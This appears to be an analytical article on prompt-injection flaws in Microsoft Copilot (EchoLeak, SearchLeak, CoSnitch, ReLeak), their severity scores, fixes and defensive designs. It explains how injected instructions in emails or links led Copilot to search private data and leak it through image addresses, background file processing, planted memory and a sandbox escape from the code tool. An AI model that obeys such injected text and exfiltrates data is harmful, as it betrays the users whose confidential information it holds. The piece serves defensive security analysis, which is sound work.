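In a Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage, several readers objected that an attack is not zero-click if it requires the user to ask a question. Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi23, defended the term, arguing that the victim only has to use a normal feature in a normal way. If the scorers had counted the question as a user action, Microsoft's score would have been 8.2 instead of 9.3, and the database's 6.5 instead of 7.5.

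Rehberger's reading is more sensible for judging the risk, because people buy Copilot to ask it questions, and no security training would have taught them to avoid asking about parental leave. Employees who never used Copilot were safe from this attack.

### Was it the first of its kind?

Aim called EchoLeak the first known zero-click AI vulnerability, and much of the press repeated the claim. Willison's commentary *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), which shares its title with Aim's account, described EchoLeak as an "extended variant" of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Rehberger also rejected the claim, pointing to Microsoft's earlier chatbot, Bing Chat, which leaked data through automatically loaded images in 2023.

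Sending data out through an approved address also had precedents. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* include two from late 2023. Google's Bard chatbot loaded images only from Google's own addresses, but an attacker could run a data-collecting program on one of them. Writer.com, an AI writing service for businesses, allowed images from a hosting service where an attacker could place one.

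Aim's better argument is that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at the poisoned content or let only limited data escape. The Writer.com victim, for instance, had to ask for a summary of the attacker's web page. With EchoLeak, Copilot's own search brought in the email. Rehberger had mentioned this route in 2024, so Aim did not invent a new type of attack. But it built a complete attack on that route and got it past three defences in a major office product, which is still a considerable achievement.

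### Does "LLM scope violation" add anything?

Aim also coined the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where instructions from an untrusted source cause a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. In EchoLeak, an outsider's email led the model to go through internal information unrelated to that email.

Ravia defends the new term, "scope violation", by comparing it with the buffer overflow, a type of flaw in which a program writes more data into an area of memory than it can hold. Once programmers had a separate name for overflows in the stack, one such area, they could develop a specific protection for them. Willison doubts that scope violation describes a new pattern or deserves its own name, because the cause is still that the model can't take account of where its text came from. Aim also had a commercial interest in the term, since it offered a product that guards against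 scope violations.

Willison is right about the cause, but "scope violation" is a narrower term than "prompt injection". A stranger's email that makes Copilot answer in the wrong language is a prompt injection but not a scope violation, because no private data is involved. The distinction is useful to developers who have given up on detecting every malicious sentence and want to limit what outside text can do. Reddy and Gujral recommend access rules based on where each piece of text came from. For example, Copilot could block outside images in any answer that draws on an outsider's email, without having to determine whether the email is malicious. A stricter rule would keep outside emails and internal files out of the same request, but then the purchasing manager could no longer ask Copilot to check a supplier's email against the contract.

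## What has Microsoft fixed, and why do similar flaws return?

Microsoft finished fixing EchoLeak in May 2025. It has since fixed at least four more flaws that could let an attacker take data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. In each case the model followed instructions that the user had not written, and Microsoft doesn't claim to have stopped the model from doing this.

In an account of its defences published a month after the EchoLeak disclosure, Microsoft (2025) assumes that some injected instructions will get through. In its guidance for other organisations, it likewise advises treating indirect prompt injection as inevitable and designing systems to contain it.

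### Lowering the odds and blocking the outcome

Microsoft divides its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which rule out a particular result whatever the model does.

Copilot's standing instructions to the model are a probabilistic defense, meaning they don't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in an email. The same is true of Spotlighting, Microsoft's method of marking outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's request. Spotlighting can put random markers around an email or a special character between all the words, so "send the figures" becomes "send^the^figures". It can also encode the whole email in a scheme that the model can decode but that looks nothing like an ordinary instruction.

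Microsoft also offers Prompt Shields, a filter similar to the XPIA classifier that EchoLeak got past. Microsoft trains the filter on known attacks and keeps updating it. To get more examples, the company ran a public contest in which over 800 people attacked an AI email assistant, and then released more than 370,000 of their prompts. This partly addresses Aim's complaint that developers lacked good collections of attacks.

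A deterministic defence can stop data theft without recognising the malicious email. After Johann Rehberger reported that images could be used to steal data, Microsoft blocked that method, and later blocked theft through certain links. Permissions work similarly, since Copilot can't leak a salary file that the user can't open. Where neither is enough, Microsoft asks the user for approval. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

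Microsoft is right to prefer deterministic defences where it can build them, but their guarantee covers only the routes that somebody thought to block. An attacker who knows of an unblocked route can succeed every time, whereas a filter fails now and then. EchoLeak sent data out through such a route, a Microsoft Teams service on the list of approved addresses.

### One fix for everyone

Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft can fix a flaw once and protect every customer. This is an advantage over software that companies install themselves, where some administrators may not apply a patch until months after its release.

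But customers have to take the repair on trust. They can't inspect the code from before or after the fix, and Microsoft's public records contain very little. For SearchLeak, the first of the 2026 flaws below, Microsoft published one sentence of technical description, a severity score and a statement that it had fully dealt with the problem. A company could try the published attack on its own Copilot, but a failed attempt wouldn't show whether Microsoft had fixed the underlying flaw or only added a filter for that wording.

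In March, Microsoft (2026) published a playbook for security teams on using logged interactions to detect and investigate prompt abuse. This may help a company notice an attack, but it doesn't show whether an existing fix will also stop a new variant.

### SearchLeak

On 4 June 2026, Microsoft disclosed CVE-2026-42824, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search. Dolev Taler of Varonis, a data-security company, found the flaw, and the company explained it on 15 June in *SearchLeak* (2026).

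The victim had to click one link, which led to a genuine Microsoft address, so the usual filters for dangerous links were unlikely to stop it. The link also carried instructions that Copilot ran as if the victim had typed them. Copilot could then search the victim's emails, calendar and files and put what it found into the address of an image. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out that login codes were an especially urgent target because they often stay valid for several minutes.

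Microsoft had a safeguard that made images in Copilot's answers harmless, but it acted only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, and so requested the image before the safeguard acted. The request went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the list of approved addresses and fetched the image from the attacker's server.

Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale but gave it only 6.5 on CVSS, which counts as medium. The CVSS score was lower because the attack requires a click and because Microsoft decided that the damage stayed within the flawed component. Microsoft had decided the opposite for EchoLeak in 2025, although both attacks leaked the same sorts of data. If it had made the same decision for SearchLeak, the score would have been 7.4.

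Microsoft recorded no exploitation, and customers had nothing to install. Varonis did not say when it reported the flaw, so outsiders cannot tell how long the fix took.

### CoSnitch and ChatMate

Varonis disclosed its next Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-24301, on 18 August 2026, the day Microsoft fixed it. The flaw was in Copilot Personal, the consumer product, so Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) is misleading when it describes an attack that takes data "from enterprises". Microsoft lists only "Copilot Web" as affected, and UNU states that the enterprise product was not affected.

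CoSnitch also needed one click on a link. An attacker could then use Copilot's ability to fetch web pages to steal data from apps the victim had connected to Copilot, such as Gmail. A related weakness let a malicious web page plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory. Microsoft gave CoSnitch a severity score of 8.8, well above SearchLeak's, because it judged that an attacker could alter data and disrupt the service as well as read data.

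Varonis had reported CoSnitch in December 2025, so the fix took about eight months. Neither Varonis nor Microsoft knew of any attacks. But Microsoft credited two people besides Varonis' researcher with finding the flaw, including one of its own employees, so it can't have been very hard to find.

Rubrik, another company that sells data-security software, also published research on a Copilot weakness in August, under the name ChatMate.

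### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three zero-click ways to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. It came from the team that found EchoLeak at Aim Security, which the network-security company Cato Networks bought in September 2025. The team now works as Cato AI Labs.

All three started like EchoLeak, with an unread email that Copilot fetched when the victim asked an ordinary work question. Microsoft's defences against cross-prompt injection failed each time, according to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. The attacks differed in how the data got out:

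- **An image.** Copilot put confidential data into an image address, the browser loaded the image, and Bing passed the data to the attacker's server. This flaw is CVE-2026-124115.
- **A file.** Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with the data in it. Microsoft's servers then processed the file in the background and contacted the attacker. This flaw is CVE-2026-124132.
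- **The code tool.** Copilot can write and run small programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in a sandbox, a sealed environment that should have no network connection. The researchers got round the seal and sent data straight to an outside server. This flaw is CVE-2026-78501.

The file route is the most unpleasant of these for a victim because data can leave after the conversation has ended. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that in Cato's tests this happened one to eight minutes later, even if nobody opened the document. The code tool route is the most embarrassing for Microsoft because its documentation guaranteed that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox.

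Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft again made the fixes on its own servers, correcting the code tool on 17 September, the file route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November.

Only the code-tool flaw had a public severity score when Cato published. The other two identifiers were still "reserved", meaning their full public records had not appeared. Faisal writes that Microsoft rated the code-tool flaw critical, with a CVSS score of 8.6. According to Antipov, the score was originally 7.4. Neither account gives the reason for the increase, but CVSS would produce exactly this change if Microsoft had first counted the victim's question to Copilot as a user action and later stopped counting it.

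ReLeak was a research project, and Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) nevertheless calls it a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims".

### How the flaws compare

Nobody has reported a real attack using any of the flaws in this table. The time to a fix for ReLeak is shortest if Cato reported the flaw on 20 August and longest if it did so on 29 July.

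| Flaw | Product | What the victim does | How data leaves | CVSS score from Microsoft | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (June 2025) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asks Copilot a question | Image, through Teams | 9.3 | Up to 5 months |
| SearchLeak (June 2026) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Clicks a link | Image, through Bing | 6.5 | Unknown |
| CoSnitch (August 2026) | Consumer Copilot | Clicks a link | Web-page fetching | 8.8 | About 8 months |
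| ReLeak, image (December 2026) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asks Copilot a question | Image, through Bing | None public | 87 to 109 days |
| ReLeak, file (December 2026) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asks Copilot a question | File that Copilot created | None public | 83 to 105 days |
| ReLeak, code tool (December 2026) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asks Copilot a question | Program that Copilot ran | 8.6 | 28 to 50 days |

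The scores are a poor guide to which flaw mattered most to a company. CoSnitch, for example, has the second-highest score but didn't affect the enterprise product.

### Why a new feature can become a new exit

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both needed a browser to send the data out, so Microsoft could concentrate on what the browser was allowed to load.

That does not block the file route, where one of Microsoft's own servers made the request, possibly after the victim had closed the browser. It also does not block the code tool route, where a program contacted the attacker directly. Both features are useful, since people reasonably want a finished spreadsheet instead of a description of one. But each gave the model another way to trigger contact with outside systems, and each needed its own barrier.

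The number of paths to test also grows. Instructions can arrive in an email, a shared document, a web page or a link. If there are four ways for instructions to get in and three ways for data to get out, Microsoft has 12 paths to test, and a fourth way out would make it 16. Testers must think of odd cases too, such as a link inside a document that nobody has opened.

Those cases are getting easier to find. Antipov describes how Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test scenarios, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Microsoft can use the same method to test a feature before releasing it, and criminals can use it to look for flaws after the release.

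### Has there been "too little progress"?

Cato gave that verdict in December, as quoted by Faisal. Cato sells products for securing AI assistants, and Varonis ends its account of CoSnitch by offering a sales demonstration. These commercial interests are a good reason to discount the companies' strong wording, but a weaker reason to doubt that the flaws existed, since Microsoft accepted and fixed them.

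The image route is the best evidence for Cato's charge. SearchLeak got data out through an approved Microsoft service, as EchoLeak had a year before. Microsoft published SearchLeak on 4 June 2026, and at least seven weeks later Cato reported that data could still get out through Bing. Microsoft had said in 2025 that it looks for variants of each reported flaw, so either it didn't look hard enough at Bing or it missed something there. Fixing this part of the problem doesn't require a breakthrough in AI.

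SearchLeak is weaker evidence of the same pattern. Taler's earlier attack, Reprompt, used a link carrying instructions against the consumer Copilot. Microsoft received that report in August 2025 and fixed the flaw in January 2026, according to The Next Web. Varonis was surprised that the trick also worked on the enterprise product, which has additional safeguards. Without a report date for SearchLeak, it is unclear whether Taler found it before or after the Reprompt fix.

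Microsoft did close the code-tool hole in 50 days at most, much faster than it had dealt with EchoLeak. It also publishes identifiers for flaws that require no action from customers, which it refused to do for the audit-log fault in 2025. One, from May 2026, covers another information-disclosure flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. On 17 September Microsoft announced 18 fixes across Azure, Copilot and its other cloud services, seven of them for flaws with the maximum score of 10 (三村, 2026, *Microsoft、Azure・Copilotなど18件の脆弱性を修正*). The long list is evidence of both Microsoft's effort and the large number of flaws in its services.

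The absence of known attacks is stronger evidence, because data stolen through EchoLeak, SearchLeak or two of the three ReLeak routes would have passed through Microsoft's own services, where Microsoft could look for traces. Microsoft said it found no misuse of EchoLeak or SearchLeak. Cato's statement about ReLeak is weaker evidence, because Cato can't see most of Copilot's traffic. Criminals may also have ignored these flaws because they had easier ways into companies that use Copilot, such as stolen passwords. That could change as AI makes such flaws easier to find.

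Cato's criticism is fair about the routes by which data can leak, but too harsh if it means Microsoft should already have stopped models from following a stranger's instructions, because nobody else has done that either.

### What a safer design would cost

Some improvements would hardly inconvenience users. Varonis recommends that developers make an answer safe before the browser displays any of it, and check every approved address for services that fetch material from elsewhere. Few people bought Copilot for images, so Microsoft could also stop its answers from loading any from outside sources.

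Larger changes would limit what the model can do after it reads outside content. The safest course would be never to combine all three parts of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta, but that would mean removing something people use.

In 2023 Willison proposed a way to keep more of the usefulness by splitting the work between two models. One takes the user's request, plans the steps and can use tools, but never reads outside text. The other reads the supplier's email but has no tools, and the first model passes its output on without reading it. An instruction in the email then can't start a search or run a program. But if the email says that the delivery dates are in an attached appendix, the planning model can't read that sentence, so nothing prompts it to open the appendix. Willison conceded that the design would make assistants harder to build and worse to use.

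Researchers from several companies and institutes, including Microsoft, have since developed several such designs. In one, the assistant commits to a list of steps before it reads anything untrusted. A malicious email might still corrupt the answer, but it couldn't add a step that sends the answer to a stranger. The assistant also couldn't change its plan if a legitimate email gave it a good reason to. Microsoft says these designs work in specific scenarios, so they may not suit a general-purpose assistant.

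Microsoft's research system FIDES uses information-flow control, an older security technique in which software tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Ordinary program code enforces the rules, so the model can't override them. If Copilot worked like this, it could still compare a supplier's email with the confidential contract and show the purchasing manager the result. But a reply to the supplier would combine an outsider's text with confidential data, so Copilot would have to refuse to send it or ask the manager first.

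One such question is easy to answer, but an agent that works through a hundred emails might ask a hundred, and by the twentieth the manager would probably be clicking "approve" without reading. Removing the questions makes the agent more useful but again gives the attacker a way to get data out.
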